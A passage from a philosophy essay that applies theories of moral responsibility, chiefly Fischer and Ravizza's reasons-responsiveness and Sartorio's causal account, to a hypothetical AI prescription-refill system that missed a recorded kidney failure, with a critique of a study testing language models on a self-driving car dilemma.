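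Many philosophers have criticised this claim. Alfred Mele describes Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years, though he would if it were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore implies that Fred is responsible for staying in on an ordinary day, which Mele thinks is the wrong result. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) says he could accept a stricter condition based on "spheres of responsiveness", so that reacting only to something as extreme as a fire might not be enough for responsibility. He also says that someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to react to a particular one.

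The claim is even harder to believe about a learned policy. It is plausible for people to the extent that they use one general capacity, something like willpower, to carry out whatever they decide. Training might instead connect each danger to refusal separately. If it made 8 of these connections but not the other 2, we could not infer the model's reaction to old blood tests from its reaction to allergies.

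It is also hard to say what "difficulty" would be for the model, which goes through the same kind of computation whether or not it refuses. The scores for "approve" and "refuse" might serve as a rough substitute. If the old blood tests bring the two scores almost level, the model came close to reacting. If the tests hardly change the scores, there is little reason to think that it could have reacted. This measure fits theories in which responsiveness comes in degrees. *An Analysis of Fischer and Ravizza's View of Moderate Reasons-Responsiveness* describes one by Coates and Swenson, which could give a system more credit for reacting to 8 reasons than for reacting to 1.

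### Missing the one reason that mattered

So far the tester has added new reasons to the case. But the patient was harmed because the model missed a reason already in it, and the model's good record on the other 11 doesn't obviously make it responsible for missing this one.

Todd and Tognazzini raise this problem with the case of Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friend. Tony recognises other people's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, can't recognise yours. He wouldn't see your pain as a reason to stop in any possible scenario where the same mechanism operates. He still seems regularly receptive, since he recognises everyone else's pain, and he is reactive, since he sometimes refrains from slapping people because it would hurt them. Fischer and Ravizza's theory therefore implies that he has guidance control when he slaps you. But it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring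 a reason he couldn't see.

Fischer and Ravizza might reply that Tony's blind spot is too bizarre to form an understandable pattern. Todd and Tognazzini answer that Tony would then not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain matters. They also consider the idea that anyone who can recognise one reason of a certain type can recognise every reason of that type. This rules out the original Tony case, but not someone who recognises every type of reason except those involving pain.

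Their preferred repair adds the condition that there must be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the same sufficient reason is present, and the agent recognises it. This seems right to me as a condition on blame, though it is less clear how to apply it to software. Suppose the nurse had entered the kidney failure under test results. If the model would then have recognised it, the model meets the condition, because the reason is the same in that scenario. If the model would miss kidney failure wherever it was recorded, it is in Tony's position.

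The condition requires only one such scenario, which makes it easy to satisfy. If the tester reworded the nurse's note in a thousand ways and the model understood only one version, it would pass, but we would still hesitate to say that it was able to recognise the kidney failure in the actual note. As with reactivity, knowing how many similar notes the model understands would be more informative.

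### Which mechanism?

All these results depend on what we count as the mechanism. Fischer acknowledges puzzles about telling one mechanism from another, though he doesn't think they are fatal to the theory. With people, we usually rely on a rough sense of the difference between deliberating and, say, acting under hypnosis. An engineer can mark out the parts of a computer system far more precisely, but we still have to decide which parts to count as the mechanism.

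| Mechanism | Receptivity | Reactivity | Moderately responsive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, with the clinic's instructions | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 | Probably |
| Only the parts of the network active on this record | 0 of 11 | Nothing to react to | No |
| The network and the forced-approval rule, tested on urgent patients | 10 of 11 | 0 of 10 | No |
| The network and the forced-approval rule, tested on other patients too | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 when the patient isn't urgent | Probably |

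The second row assumes that separate parts of the network detect allergies, pregnancy and so on, and that these parts are inactive when there is nothing to detect. If the mechanism includes only what was active, it leaves out the detectors and so can't recognise any of the 11 reasons. This reading would make people unresponsive to reasons too, though it might look the most faithful to "the process that actually produced the act". When I cross an empty road, the part of my brain that would notice a lorry may be inactive, but its presence is still part of why I'm crossing carefully.

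Defining the mechanism as the whole network could be too broad, however. Suppose the model always overlooks kidney failure in a nurse's note when it processes a refill, but spots it if someone asks, "Is there anything dangerous in this note?" The weights are the same both times. The model was therefore able to recognise the reason if the mechanism is the network alone, but it may not have been if the mechanism is the network carrying out the clinic's instructions. The instructions shaped how the model read this record, so it seems better to include them in the mechanism.

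The last two rows show an odd result of requiring only one scenario. The combined mechanism passes, although it could never refuse this patient, because the forced-approval rule turns every refusal for an urgent patient into an approval. It passes because urgency is a fact about the patient and not part of the mechanism. The same mechanism would refuse an allergic patient who wasn't urgent, assuming that the model itself decides both cases alike, and Fischer and Ravizza require only one such refusal. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable has another reason to give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece.

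### Making the mechanism one's own

Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. According to Fischer and Ravizza, an agent makes a mechanism its own by "taking responsibility" for it, which people usually do gradually as they grow up. Fischer lists three conditions:

1. The agent sees itself as the source of its behaviour, in the sense that its choices have effects in the world.
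2. It accepts that it is a fair target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude because of how it acts.
3. It bases this view of itself on the evidence in an appropriate way.

These conditions concern kinds of process, not just single acts. Ovenden, in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, explains that agents take an attitude towards a kind of process and see themselves as the agents of the behaviour it produces. The refill system would have to view its way of deciding refills like this. It can probably generate a sentence claiming responsibility for its decisions, but that is weak evidence that it has such a view. Whether a trained system can satisfy the conditions at all also depends partly on how it came to have the view.

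Fischer is open to dropping the second condition and keeping only the first and third. Mele imagines Phil, who reads philosophy, becomes convinced that nobody is morally responsible, and so no longer considers himself a fair target of blame. It would be strange if this excused everything he did afterwards. Without the second condition, an AI system would need an accurate view of its own effects on the world, but wouldn't need to think that anyone should resent it.

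### Responsive agents and able agents

The philosopher Carl Ginet suggested that Fischer and Ravizza should stop talking about mechanisms and ask whether the agent, as he actually was, would have responded to other reasons. Fischer found this promising but expected the same trouble to return, because we would still have to say which features of the agent must stay fixed when we imagine him facing other reasons. Michael McKenna has developed his own agent-based theory that keeps the lesson of Frankfurt cases.

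An agent-based theory rules out the reading on which only the active parts of the network count, since those parts aren't an agent. The refill system might also count as more responsive to reasons on such a theory. Suppose the system answered routine requests quickly and wrote out its reasoning only for requests that looked complicated. Fischer and Ravizza would test the quick process, because that is what produced the approval. An agent-based theorist could test the whole system, including its ability to stop and think. This seems closer to how we treat a pharmacist who approves a dangerous prescription out of habit. We blame her partly because she could have thought about it. But we still have to decide what the agent includes, and including the forced-approval rule creates the same difficulty as before.

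In Susan Wolf's theory, blame requires the ability to do otherwise, but praise doesn't. Wolf holds that free will is the ability to act in accordance with what is true and good. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons can deserve praise even if she couldn't have done otherwise, since the ability to act irrationally wouldn't make her any freer. But if someone does wrong and couldn't have acted on the reasons against it, blaming her would be unreasonable. Dana Nelkin later defended a related view with the same asymmetry.

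In the refill case, this asymmetry favours the system. If it refuses an allergic patient because the drug would harm her, Wolf could give it credit even if it couldn't have decided otherwise. But approving the refill was a mistake, so the system can be blamed for it only if it could have refused because of the patient's kidneys. Wolf thinks human wrongdoers can have this kind of ability in a physically determined world, because physical determination doesn't imply psychological determination. The laws of physics might settle what a person does even though her beliefs, desires and character don't.

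This gap is harder to find in the refill system because the record contains the considerations the system has to weigh, and the policy maps each complete record to one decision. List's distinction between levels might allow for the gap, since a broad state, such as taking the patient to be stable, can leave both approval and refusal possible. But we would need evidence that the system could recognise the reason to refuse while in that state. I think Wolf would be less willing than Fischer and Ravizza to blame the system, unless it could have understood the nurse's note.

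The dispositional accounts of Vihvelin, Smith and Fara treat the forced-approval rule differently. Hu (2022) notes in *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* that Nelkin, Smith and Vihvelin don't accept the usual reasoning about Frankfurt cases. A dispositional theorist can say that a backup doesn't take away the ability to do otherwise. A glass wrapped in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if someone drops it. Fara calls such abilities "masked". On this view, the model keeps its disposition to refuse allergic patients, and the forced-approval rule only stops that disposition from having its usual effect. Vihvelin could therefore agree with Fischer and Ravizza that the rule is no excuse, but her reason would be that the system was able to refuse, while they would say it doesn't matter whether it was.

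Smith's version requires more testing because it uses rational capacities to distinguish recklessness, weakness and compulsion. A reckless person fails to believe something she has the capacity to believe, a weak person fails to act on a judgment she has the capacity to act on, and a compulsive person lacks the capacity to act on her judgment. One way to tell these apart is to look at many similar situations. If the model understands most rewordings of the nurse's note, its mistake looks like recklessness. If it understands none of them, it lacked the capacity and has an excuse. The same method works for the old blood tests, which the model noticed and ignored. Its failure resembles weakness if it refuses when given most slightly different records with old blood tests, and is closer to compulsion if it never refuses.

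Some philosophers think that all these theories make abilities too passive. A glass doesn't decide whether to break when dropped, but an agent with the ability to refuse seems to settle whether to refuse, and it isn't obvious that any collection of dispositions amounts to this. If they are right, the problem arises for human beings as well as for the refill system, because these theories are meant to explain human abilities.

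### Four language models and a car

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tried to test some of these capacities in OpenAI's GPT-4 and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, all now old models. Porter set the temperature to zero to make the models deterministic and used Daniel Dennett's compatibilism to decide what to look for, mainly responsiveness to reasons, deliberation and consistency with the system's own values.

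Each model considered a self-driving car that had to either hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff and kill its only passenger. The model rated both outcomes on a scale from −100 to +100 and chose between them. Then Porter told the model that the passenger was its mother, increased the number of pedestrians until the model changed its decision, and added friends who watched and pleaded with it. Finally, Porter asked the model to review its decisions, look for inconsistencies and change its moral framework if necessary.

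All four models first chose to sacrifice the passenger, but switched when the passenger was their mother. The table shows how many pedestrians it then took for them to sacrifice her.

| Model | Before friends pleaded | After friends pleaded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

All four models identified inconsistencies when they reviewed their answers. Three disagreed with some of their earlier decisions, and two proposed changes to their framework. Porter takes the results as compelling evidence that deterministic systems can have key features of compatibilist free will.

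The results show that the models' answers depended on the details, but they are far from showing that the models responded to reasons. Porter's hypothesis would have failed only if the decisions had stayed the same throughout, so nearly any change counted in its favour. Responding to reasons requires changing one's mind because of things that are actually reasons, and it is hard to see why some friends' pleading should make it right to let hundreds more pedestrians die. According to Porter, the models later recognised that social pressure had influenced them too much. So both the change and the models' later judgement that it was a mistake count as support for the hypothesis.

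The study also can't show whether the models' judgments formed an understandable pattern. A model that sacrifices its mother to save 8 pedestrians should do the same for 9 and for 90, but Porter reports only the point at which each model switched. The ratings also seem to be an unreliable guide to how the models made their decisions. The results for o1-preview alone include three ratings below −100, the bottom of the scale, and GPT-4 once rated both options −100 and chose one anyway. Porter also infers that the models experienced "cognitive dissonance", but the evidence is what they wrote when asked to reflect on it.

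Porter acknowledges that four models and a few versions of one dilemma are too little to generalise from. The results are also limited as evidence about the refill case, because the models were discussing imaginary pedestrians and an imaginary mother. A model could reason well about such a story and still approve the wrong drug, or reason badly about it and approve the right one.

### Can an unused capacity explain anything?

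Even perfect test results would show only what the system does with other records. The patient had only one record, and the system approved her refill. It is puzzling how refusals that never happened could help make the system responsible for this approval, a problem Hu calls the challenge of irrelevance.

Sartorio raises the challenge with a variation on the story of Frank and Furt. Frank shoots Furt in revenge, but would have refrained if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for the same sort of reasons, but would have done so even if he had learned that his enemy had five such children. Reasons-responsiveness theorists conclude that Frank acts freely and Insensitive Frank doesn't. But the two shootings seem to have come about the same way. If responsibility depends only on how an act actually came about, it is unclear how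 only one of them could be responsible.

Fischer's answer is that other possible scenarios matter only because they help describe the dispositions of what actually happened. Hu thinks this leaves the two sides in danger of arguing over words, since they disagree about what belongs to the "actual sequence". He therefore restates the challenge as a conflict between three claims:

1. An agent must be reasons-responsive to be morally responsible.
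2. Reasons-responsiveness that the agent doesn't exercise is irrelevant to the causal explanation of the act.
3. If a fact is irrelevant to the causal explanation of an act, it is irrelevant to the agent's responsibility.

Each has some support. The third explains why we can ignore the neuroscientist who never intervenes. The second seems plausible because, if a fragile glass falls and doesn't break, its fragility apparently doesn't help explain why it is intact. Hu argues that people who reject Frankfurt cases face the challenge as well. Gunnar Björnsson and Karl Persson have proposed that when we hold someone responsible, we are judging that their motives explain the act in a significant way. If that is right, a capacity that doesn't help explain the act again looks irrelevant.

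Hu rejects the second claim, using David Lewis's model of causal explanation. Lewis thought that we explain an event by giving some information about its causal history. A stricter model requires us to cite things that causally influenced the event, but Lewis's model also lets us cite things that didn't. Helen Beebee, for example, denies that absences are causes, but accepts that the orchids died because Flora didn't water them.

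Hu argues that responsiveness gives us information about the mental states that actually produced the act. Information about what might have happened isn't enough, because the neuroscientist's plans provide that too, and Hu doesn't want them to become relevant again. Frank believes that Furt should be killed, but he would revise this belief if he learned about the children. Insensitive Frank would keep his belief even then. According to functionalists, a belief's identity depends partly on how it would interact with other mental states, so the two beliefs are different even though they have the same content. A belief that no evidence can change is more like a delusion, such as the belief in Capgras syndrome that an impostor has replaced a friend. Frank's responsiveness therefore shows that a normally working belief led him to shoot.

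We can ask the same question about two refill systems. Suppose another clinic's system approves the same refill but would have approved it with any of the 11 reasons added. Hu could say that the first system has a state that represents the drug as safe, because evidence of danger usually changes that state. On this view, the corresponding state in the other system hardly represents safety at all, because no evidence changes it. If the two states differ, a difference in responsiveness is evidence about what produced each approval.

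But the difference might lie entirely in parts of the network that were inactive on this record. The two systems could carry out the same active computation, even though only one has detectors for allergies and pregnancy. A functionalist can say that their states differ, because those states would interact differently with other parts of the network. Sartorio can reply that this only redescribes what would have happened. To answer her, the functionalist would have to show that the inactive detectors, or the absence of anything for them to detect, contributed to the approval. Sartorio thinks absences can contribute, because she counts them among an act's actual causes.

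## Treating absent reasons as causes: Sartorio's account

Suppose again that two refill systems approve the same request, but only the first would have refused if the patient had been allergic to the drug. Sartorio thinks the two approvals can therefore differ in their actual causes. In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), she argues that absences can be causes. On this view, the absence of an allergy could help cause the first system's approval but not the second's, even if the approvals shared every other cause.

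Two journals ran discussions of the book in 2018. In *Philosophical Studies*, Randolph Clarke, Alfred Mele and Derk Pereboom commented on it, and Sartorio answered them in *Replies to critics* (2018). In *teorema*, Sartorio answered Ann Whittle, Carlos Moya and Peter Graham in a different article with the same title, *Replies to Critics* (2018).

### How an absence gets into the causes of an act

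Sartorio holds the strict form of the actual-sequence view, on which an act's freedom depends only on its causes. Freedom here means the control that responsibility requires. Franklin points out that Fischer and Ravizza require the agent's mechanism to be responsive and to be the agent's own, and that neither fact always seems to be among the causes of a free act.

Looking only at an act's causes seems to give the wrong answer about addiction. An addict and a non-addict may both take a drug because they strongly want it. The addict seems to have less control, yet the same kind of desire causes both acts. Sartorio (2018), in *Précis of Causation and free will*, says that the non-addict's act has further causes. When non-addicts decide to take the drug, they are also responding to the absence of certain emergencies, such as a child who needs to get to hospital. Addicts would take the drug even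 in such an emergency, so these absences play a smaller part in their decision, or none. We tend to overlook such causes, partly because people respond to absences unconsciously.

Sartorio makes the idea more intuitive with the example of a prudent driver called Ann. Ann is responding to the fact that the road continues ahead of her, and also to the fact that no fire engine is approaching with its siren on, though she probably isn't thinking about fire engines. She would slow down if one appeared, but Sartorio thinks we mean more than that when we call her driving prudent. We mean that she is driving prudently now, because her driving is partly a response to the absence of fire engines and similar hazards.

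Sartorio generalises from these cases to a condition that she calls causal reasons-sensitivity. An agent is reasons-sensitive in doing something when the agent does it on the basis of:

- the absence of sufficient reasons not to do it, "for an appropriately wide range of such reasons", and
- perhaps also the presence of reasons to do it.

"On the basis of" has a causal meaning here. The absence has to cause the act in the right way, not through a fluke.

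Sartorio claims that this condition avoids counterfactuals altogether. She also claims that because it applies to the agent as a whole, nobody has to decide what counts as the mechanism, a question that caused Fischer and Ravizza much trouble. Whittle (2018), in *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom*, doubts both claims. She also notes that Sartorio offers only a necessary condition, so an agent could meet it and still not be free.

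### What causation would have to be like

Sartorio argues that causation has a few particular features, and her account of freedom relies on them. She doesn't offer a complete theory of causation.

Sartorio's account assumes that absences can be causes, as when a plant dies because nobody watered it. It also assumes that an effect can have a cause it didn't need. Frank's reasons cause him to choose to shoot, but without them the neuroscientist would have intervened and Frank would have made the same choice. So a cause can't be defined as something without which the effect would not have happened.

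Sartorio still thinks that a cause must make a difference, in a weaker sense:

*C* causes *E* only if the absence of *C* would not have caused *E*.

Franklin describes Sartorio's example of an army with far more perfect soldiers than it needs. The army would still have won if any one soldier had been missing, so the victory doesn't depend on any particular soldier. But each soldier who fights contributes something to the victory that his absence would not have contributed.

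This principle creates a problem in Frank's case. If Frank had lacked his reasons to shoot, their absence would have prompted the neuroscientist to intervene, and the intervention would have caused the choice to shoot. If whatever causes an event also causes that event's effects, the absence of Frank's reasons would then have caused the choice. By the difference-making principle, his reasons could not have caused his choice.

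Sartorio therefore denies that causation is always transitive. It seems not to be in ordinary cases, such as when a falling rock makes a hiker duck and ducking saves her life. Nobody would say that the rock saved her. Sartorio thinks that the absence of Frank's reasons would similarly have threatened his choice, and that the neuroscientist would have cancelled the threat. Something that threatens an outcome usually isn't a cause of it, even if it prompts the intervention that brings the outcome about.

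Franklin doubts that there would be any threat. The neuroscientist is already in place to ensure that Frank chooses to shoot whatever happens. Franklin compares the absence of Frank's reasons to a lit fuse that sets off a bomb and destroys a house. Whoever lights the fuse causes the house to blow up, and whatever triggers the neuroscientist likewise seems to cause what the neuroscientist does. Causation sometimes fails to carry over from one step in a chain to the next, but that doesn't show that it fails here.

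Whittle argues against the difference-making principle itself with the case of Weak-Willed Frank. If Frank decides to kill Furt, his decision switches off the device in his brain, and he might then lose his nerve. If he doesn't decide to kill Furt, the device guarantees the killing. Frank decides to kill Furt and does. His decision seems to be a cause of the death, but if he hadn't made it, its absence would also have been a cause, because it would have made the death more likely.

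Sartorio also defends the principle by appealing to blame. She thinks if doing something would make you responsible for an outcome, not doing it couldn't also make you responsible for that outcome. Whittle replies with the case of Wiley Frank, who finds out about the device and deliberately waits for it to make him kill Furt, so that he has an excuse. Whittle thinks he is responsible for the death whether he decides to kill Furt or waits. Sartorio compares him to an assassin who sees a second assassin ready to shoot and holds his fire to avoid the blame. This assassin has murderous intentions, but he isn't responsible for the death. The comparison is imperfect because the second assassin is another person who can take the blame, whereas Wiley Frank's own hand pulls the trigger.

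Anić and Pećnjak (2020) go further in *Free will, causation, and Sartorio's Causation and Free Will*, arguing that no plausible theory of causation could combine all the features Sartorio relies on. She could lose some of these arguments and keep her view of freedom, because she says that freedom can depend on actual causes even if some of her principles about causation are false. But she would then need another explanation of why Frank's reasons count as causes despite the neuroscientist.

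### Noticing that nothing is there

Ann isn't thinking about fire engines, so in what sense does she act on their absence? Clarke (2018) points out in *Free will, causation, and absence* that the answer depends on what reasons are. If reasons are facts, acting for a reason normally involves recognising the fact, so acting on the absence of a reason might require recognising that it is absent. But people rarely recognise more than a few of the reasons they don't have, so on this reading they would act on very few absences.

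Clarke suggests that free will may require only a less demanding kind of sensitivity to absences. Ann fails to recognise a fire engine because there isn't one, and this failure helps to keep her driving at the same speed. If reasons are states of mind, as Davidson thought, the absence of a belief or a desire could play the same role. Sartorio accepts this but adds that absences and reasons work differently on either view, since acting on an absence requires only that some mental state is missing.

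A medical record illustrates the difference between Clarke's two readings. If the record reads "Allergies: none", the refill system can register that the patient has no allergies. If the allergy field is blank, perhaps because nobody asked her, the system can only fail to register an allergy. An approval could be a response to the lack of an allergy warning in either case, but only the "none" entry gives the system evidence that the drug is safe in this respect. Sartorio's condition doesn't make this distinction, although a careful pharmacist would.

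Clarke also raises the problem that someone might be completely insane, with beliefs and desires that have lost all contact with reality, and still respond to the presence and absence of those beliefs and desires. It is doubtful that such a person has free will. Sartorio answers that the reasons and absences that cause an act must form an understandable pattern. Fischer and Ravizza have a similar requirement, but hers applies only to the actual causes.

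If reasons are facts, the opposite problem arises. Suppose something outside my control keeps me from finding out that it is raining. My decision to leave my umbrella at home isn't sensitive to the rain, but Clarke thinks I could still make it freely. Sartorio replies that we should look at the reasons a person has. I may leave the umbrella because I have evidence that it is dry, or because I have no reason to think it is raining, and I can be sensitive to reasons either way. The same reply would cover a system that approves a refill for a patient whose failing kidneys nobody has recorded. The system could be responding to having no sign of kidney trouble.

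### The foot and the nurse's note

In the refill case, a nurse recorded the kidney failure, but the system missed it. Clarke describes similar cases, in which I negligently fail to notice a fact that is a sufficient reason not to do what I am doing. This fact doesn't cause my act, because I didn't notice it. The absences of many other reasons don't cause it either, because I was so careless that I wouldn't have noticed those reasons if they had been present. But I was capable of noticing such reasons. Clarke thinks this capacity is a central part of my freedom, and it is not among the causes of what I did.

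Sartorio asks us to imagine that I step on your foot without noticing it. Suppose I was so careless that I would have stepped on it even if you had been yelling at me to stop and a flashing sign had been pointing at your foot. Then it is hard to believe that I was able to respond to reasons of this kind. If I was able to, some warnings would have stopped me, and their absence was among the causes of my step. So she thinks that when someone really has this ability, the actual causes of what they do always reflect it.

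In the refill case, the flashing sign might be a red banner reading "Kidney failure: do not prescribe". If the system would have refused because of the banner, its approval was partly a response to the banner's absence. If it would have approved anyway, we have little reason to think it could respond to kidney failure at all.

This is a good reply to the claim that capacities leave no trace. It is less clear that the trace matches the capacity Clarke has in mind, which is to notice the foot itself and not just a flashing sign. Sartorio could say that a system that can read most nurses' notes differs from one that needs a banner because it responds to the absence of many more warnings. But this assumes that a clearer note would have been a further reason to refuse. If reasons are facts about the patient, her failing kidneys were already the reason, and a clearer note would only have made it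 easier to see. Sartorio's reply therefore works best if the relevant reasons are those the system has, given what it can take in.

Clarke admits that Sartorio's theory may still give the right verdict on the negligent person, because other absences might meet her condition. The same reasoning could be too generous to the refill system's critics, since the system could respond to a wide range of absent dangers, and so count as reasons-sensitive in approving the refill, even though it did not respond to the only danger that was present. Like Fischer and Ravizza's theory, Sartorio's condition needs an addition to handle an agent that is insensitive to the one reason that matters.

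### When the act would have happened anyway

Without the neuroscientist, Frank would have spared Furt if he had known of five children who depended on Furt, so it is natural to think that the absence of this reason helped cause his choice to shoot. With the neuroscientist present, Frank would have chosen to shoot even if he had known of the children. Sartorio built her theory to explain why Frank is free in this situation, so she needs the absence of the reason to be a cause here too.

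Clarke doubts that Furt's lack of children is a cause of Frank's choice to shoot. Philosophers commonly say that an absence causes an effect if the missing thing would have prevented the effect. Furt's having children would not have prevented Frank's choice, because the neuroscientist would have stepped in. Sartorio can answer that her principle allows the absence to be a cause, since the presence of children would not have caused Frank to choose to shoot. But the principle states only a necessary condition for causation, so, as Clarke points out, meeting it does not establish that the absence is a cause.

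Clarke supports the point with another of Sartorio's cases, Accomplice. I see a man being robbed and beaten and decide not to call the police. Unknown to me, the robber has an accomplice who would have cut the phone lines if I had picked up the phone. Sartorio says that my failure to try to call the police doesn't cause the police not to be called. More generally, she is tempted to say that an omission can't cause an outcome that would have happened without it. Clarke asks why an absent reason should be any different. If somebody fails to offer Frank a reward for doing something, that person has omitted an action and Frank lacks a reason. It would be odd for the missing reason to have causal powers that the omission lacks.

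Sartorio calls this a fair question and tries out two answers. The first comes from Phil Dowe, who denies that absences are causes but thinks they can be what he calls quasi-causes. Roughly, an absence quasi-causes an effect if the missing thing would have prevented the effect by interfering with the process that actually produced it. In Dowe's example, a father doesn't warn a speeding driver, who hits the father's child. Dowe counts the father's failure as a quasi-cause of the accident even if a second car would have hit the child anyway, because a warning would have interrupted the process that actually led to the accident.

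If Frank had known about the children, that knowledge would have interrupted his deliberation, so its absence quasi-caused his choice. In Accomplice, trying to call the police would not have interrupted what the robbers were doing. Dowe's account therefore seems to give Sartorio the difference she wants. But Clarke lists Dowe's definition among those that don't count the absence as a cause of Frank's choice. Sartorio and Clarke seem to disagree about what it means to prevent something. Sartorio thinks it is enough that the actual process would have stopped, while Clarke asks whether the choice would still have occurred. Sartorio also isn't sure she accepts Dowe's account. She finds it far from clear that an absence's causal powers should depend on whether there is one unstoppable process or a stoppable one with a backup.

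Her other answer is that choices differ from outcomes outside the agent. Randy, a conscientious driver, decides to move off at a green light. He is responding to the light and to the absence of sirens and of cars about to run the red light. Adding a neuroscientist who would have forced the same choice doesn't seem to change what he is responding to. Later, Randy daydreams, misses his turn and arrives late for work. Roadworks had closed the shorter route anyway, so missing the turn doesn't seem to have made him late. Sartorio suggests that agents have dispositions to respond to reasons and to their absence, and that these dispositions can operate whether or not a backup exists. Other absences may not be backed by such dispositions.

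The clinic's rule for urgent patients acts only after the model has decided, so the model would still have refused an allergic patient. We can therefore readily say that the absence of an allergy helped cause the model's decision. But the pharmacy would have received the approval even if the patient had been allergic. On Dowe's account, as Sartorio reads it, the absence of an allergy still quasi-caused this approval, because an allergy would have interrupted the process that led to it. If only choices can have such causes, whether the absence helped cause the approval depends on whether issuing the approval is internal to the system or an outcome outside it. Redrawing the system's boundary would then change what caused the approval, so "internal" seems to need a more exact meaning before Sartorio's second answer can apply to software.

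Whittle raises a related difficulty about people. Suppose the neuroscientist's device is lodged in Frank's brain and in some sense part of him. Then Frank as a whole would have chosen to shoot no matter what reasons he had. We can say that the absence of children made a difference only if we consider his deliberation separately from the device. But that deliberation is a process within the agent, which is what Fischer and Ravizza call a mechanism, so Sartorio may have the same problem they do. The same difficulty arises for the refill system if we treat the forced-approval rule as part of it.

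Sartorio treats actions and omissions differently, which causes another problem for a system with only two outputs. In her reply to Graham, she discusses Pete, who decides not to call the police while a neuroscientist stands ready to force the same decision. She holds Pete responsible for deciding not to call, but not for failing to decide to call, since he couldn't have decided to call. Cyr, in *Review of Carolina Sartorio’s Causation and Free Will*, objects that an action and an omission can be the same thing, as when someone who should raise an arm holds still instead. For the refill system, approving a request is the same thing as failing to refuse it. If the system includes the rule for urgent patients, Sartorio's view might imply that it could be responsible for the approval but not for the failure to refuse, although these seem to be two descriptions of one output.

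### Abilities and explanations underneath the causes

In *Reasons sensitivity, causes and counterfactuals*, Moya Espí calls it "highly contentious" that absences can be causes. If an electrical fault caused a fire that a sprinkler would have put out, he would say that the lack of a sprinkler helps explain the fire without causing it. Sartorio thinks she could restate her theory in those terms. Whether or not we call the lack of a sprinkler a cause, it is relevant in a way that the lack of a stuffed animal is not, because a sprinkler would have put the fire out. She needs only some relation, which may be more basic than causation by absence, that connects absences to what an agent does and can support responsibility.

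Pereboom made a similar proposal and suggested two revisions to Sartorio's account. The first was to replace causation by absences with causal explanation by absences, which is much less controversial. Sartorio accepts this, provided that explanation keeps its link to responsibility. Beebee's view of the unwatered orchids, for example, would meet this condition. On that view, we learn from Flora's failure to water them that the history of their death includes no watering by her, and that in other relevant situations her watering would have kept them alive.

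Pereboom's second revision to Sartorio's account was to let dispositions explain behaviour without reducing them to anything else. He worried that her account gives dispositions no role, because reasons and absences seem to be the only causes. Sartorio answers that reasons and absences might cause an act because the agent exercised a disposition to respond to them. She takes no position on whether dispositions reduce to anything more basic.

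Whittle makes the more ambitious claim that abilities make us free. In one of her examples, John sees a child drowning and does nothing. Whether he could have saved the child depends largely on facts about him, such as whether he can swim in that water and whether he has a paralysing phobia of it. Someone who thinks that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise can therefore agree that freedom depends on what actually happened, because John's abilities are part of the actual situation. If so, Sartorio's central claim doesn't distinguish her view from the views she opposes.

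Sartorio replies that her view is the outline of a theory, which different people can complete in different ways. There are at least two possibilities:

1. John's ability to save the child explains why his failure to try caused the death, and this causal fact makes him responsible.
2. A counterfactual, that he would have saved the child if he had tried, explains both his ability and the causal fact. Only the causal fact then makes him responsible, and the ability is a by-product.

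If the second possibility is right, abilities seem to ground freedom only because they share a source with the causes that do ground it. Sartorio doesn't choose between the two possibilities. She makes the same reply to Moya. In his example, Carlos steals a library book but would not have done so if he had believed the theft would ruin his family. Moya thinks Carlos's capacity to deliberate explains both what he would have done and why the absence of this belief matters. Sartorio can accept that, as long as the capacity helps explain what actually caused the theft.

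This neutrality makes her theory easier to accept, but also harder to distinguish from its rivals. When Whittle looks for a reason to believe that the absence of children caused Frank's choice, the only one she finds is that he would have chosen differently if he had thought of them. Fischer and Ravizza's theory uses almost the same test. Franklin adds that it is unclear how Sartorio gets from counterfactual dependence to causation, since she has argued elsewhere that the first isn't sufficient for the second. Cyr finds her book unclear about whether counterfactual facts or actual causes are more basic. In some places, counterfactual facts seem to help ground freedom, and in another, the actual causes seem to ground the counterfactual facts.

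Sartorio answers that counterfactuals matter only when they help determine what actually caused or explained an act, whereas in Fischer and Ravizza's theory they matter regardless. This difference is real but small. Fischer and Ravizza could count the model and the forced-approval rule as a responsive mechanism because the combination would refuse an allergic patient who wasn't urgent. That scenario changes the patient's urgency as well as her allergies, so it is poor evidence that the absence of an allergy helped cause this approval, and Sartorio could ignore it. Her condition also requires a wide range of absences, so a single refusal wouldn't satisfy it.

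But if we set aside the backup and change one reason at a time, keeping the rest of the record the same, we will usually classify the responses the same way under both theories. The theories then differ mostly on why the results matter. Fischer and Ravizza think the results reveal a capacity that responsibility requires. Sartorio thinks they are evidence about what caused this particular approval.

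Computers may give her view some extra support. Suppose part of the refill network detects allergies and outputs a number that later parts add to the score for "refuse". When the record contains no allergy, the detector outputs zero, and the later parts add that zero. The other clinic's network has no such detector. So the two approvals differ in what actually happened inside the machines, which is harder to show for Frank and Insensitive Frank. A critic can still say that adding zero contributes nothing, and that the zero matters only because of the number the detector would have output if there had been an allergy.

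### Which missing inputs are absent reasons?

Sartorio and these critics are writing about people, so applying her condition to a learned policy means extending it, perhaps in ways she would reject. The main difficulty is that there are far too many absences. Because the policy's output depends on its whole input, it can depend on the absence of irrelevant text, such as a poem, as well as on the absence of an allergy from the refill record.

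The problem also arises for people. In *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*, Hu points out that if the absence of interesting films causes someone to stay at home for the weekend, so does the absence of brutal intruders who would drive them out. Clarke imagines a space alien who would destroy Frank if any neuroscientist planned to interfere with him. If there is such a neuroscientist, the alien's absence is a cause of Frank's choice, but it obviously has nothing to do with his freedom. Sartorio allows for this by saying that only the *relevant* causes matter. To apply her account to the refill system, we need a way to identify the relevant causes.

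As before, let π be the policy and *x* the actual input. Write *x* + *a* for the same input with one missing consideration *a* added. Two sets are then worth separating:

- *D* contains every *a* for which π(*x* + *a*) = refuse.
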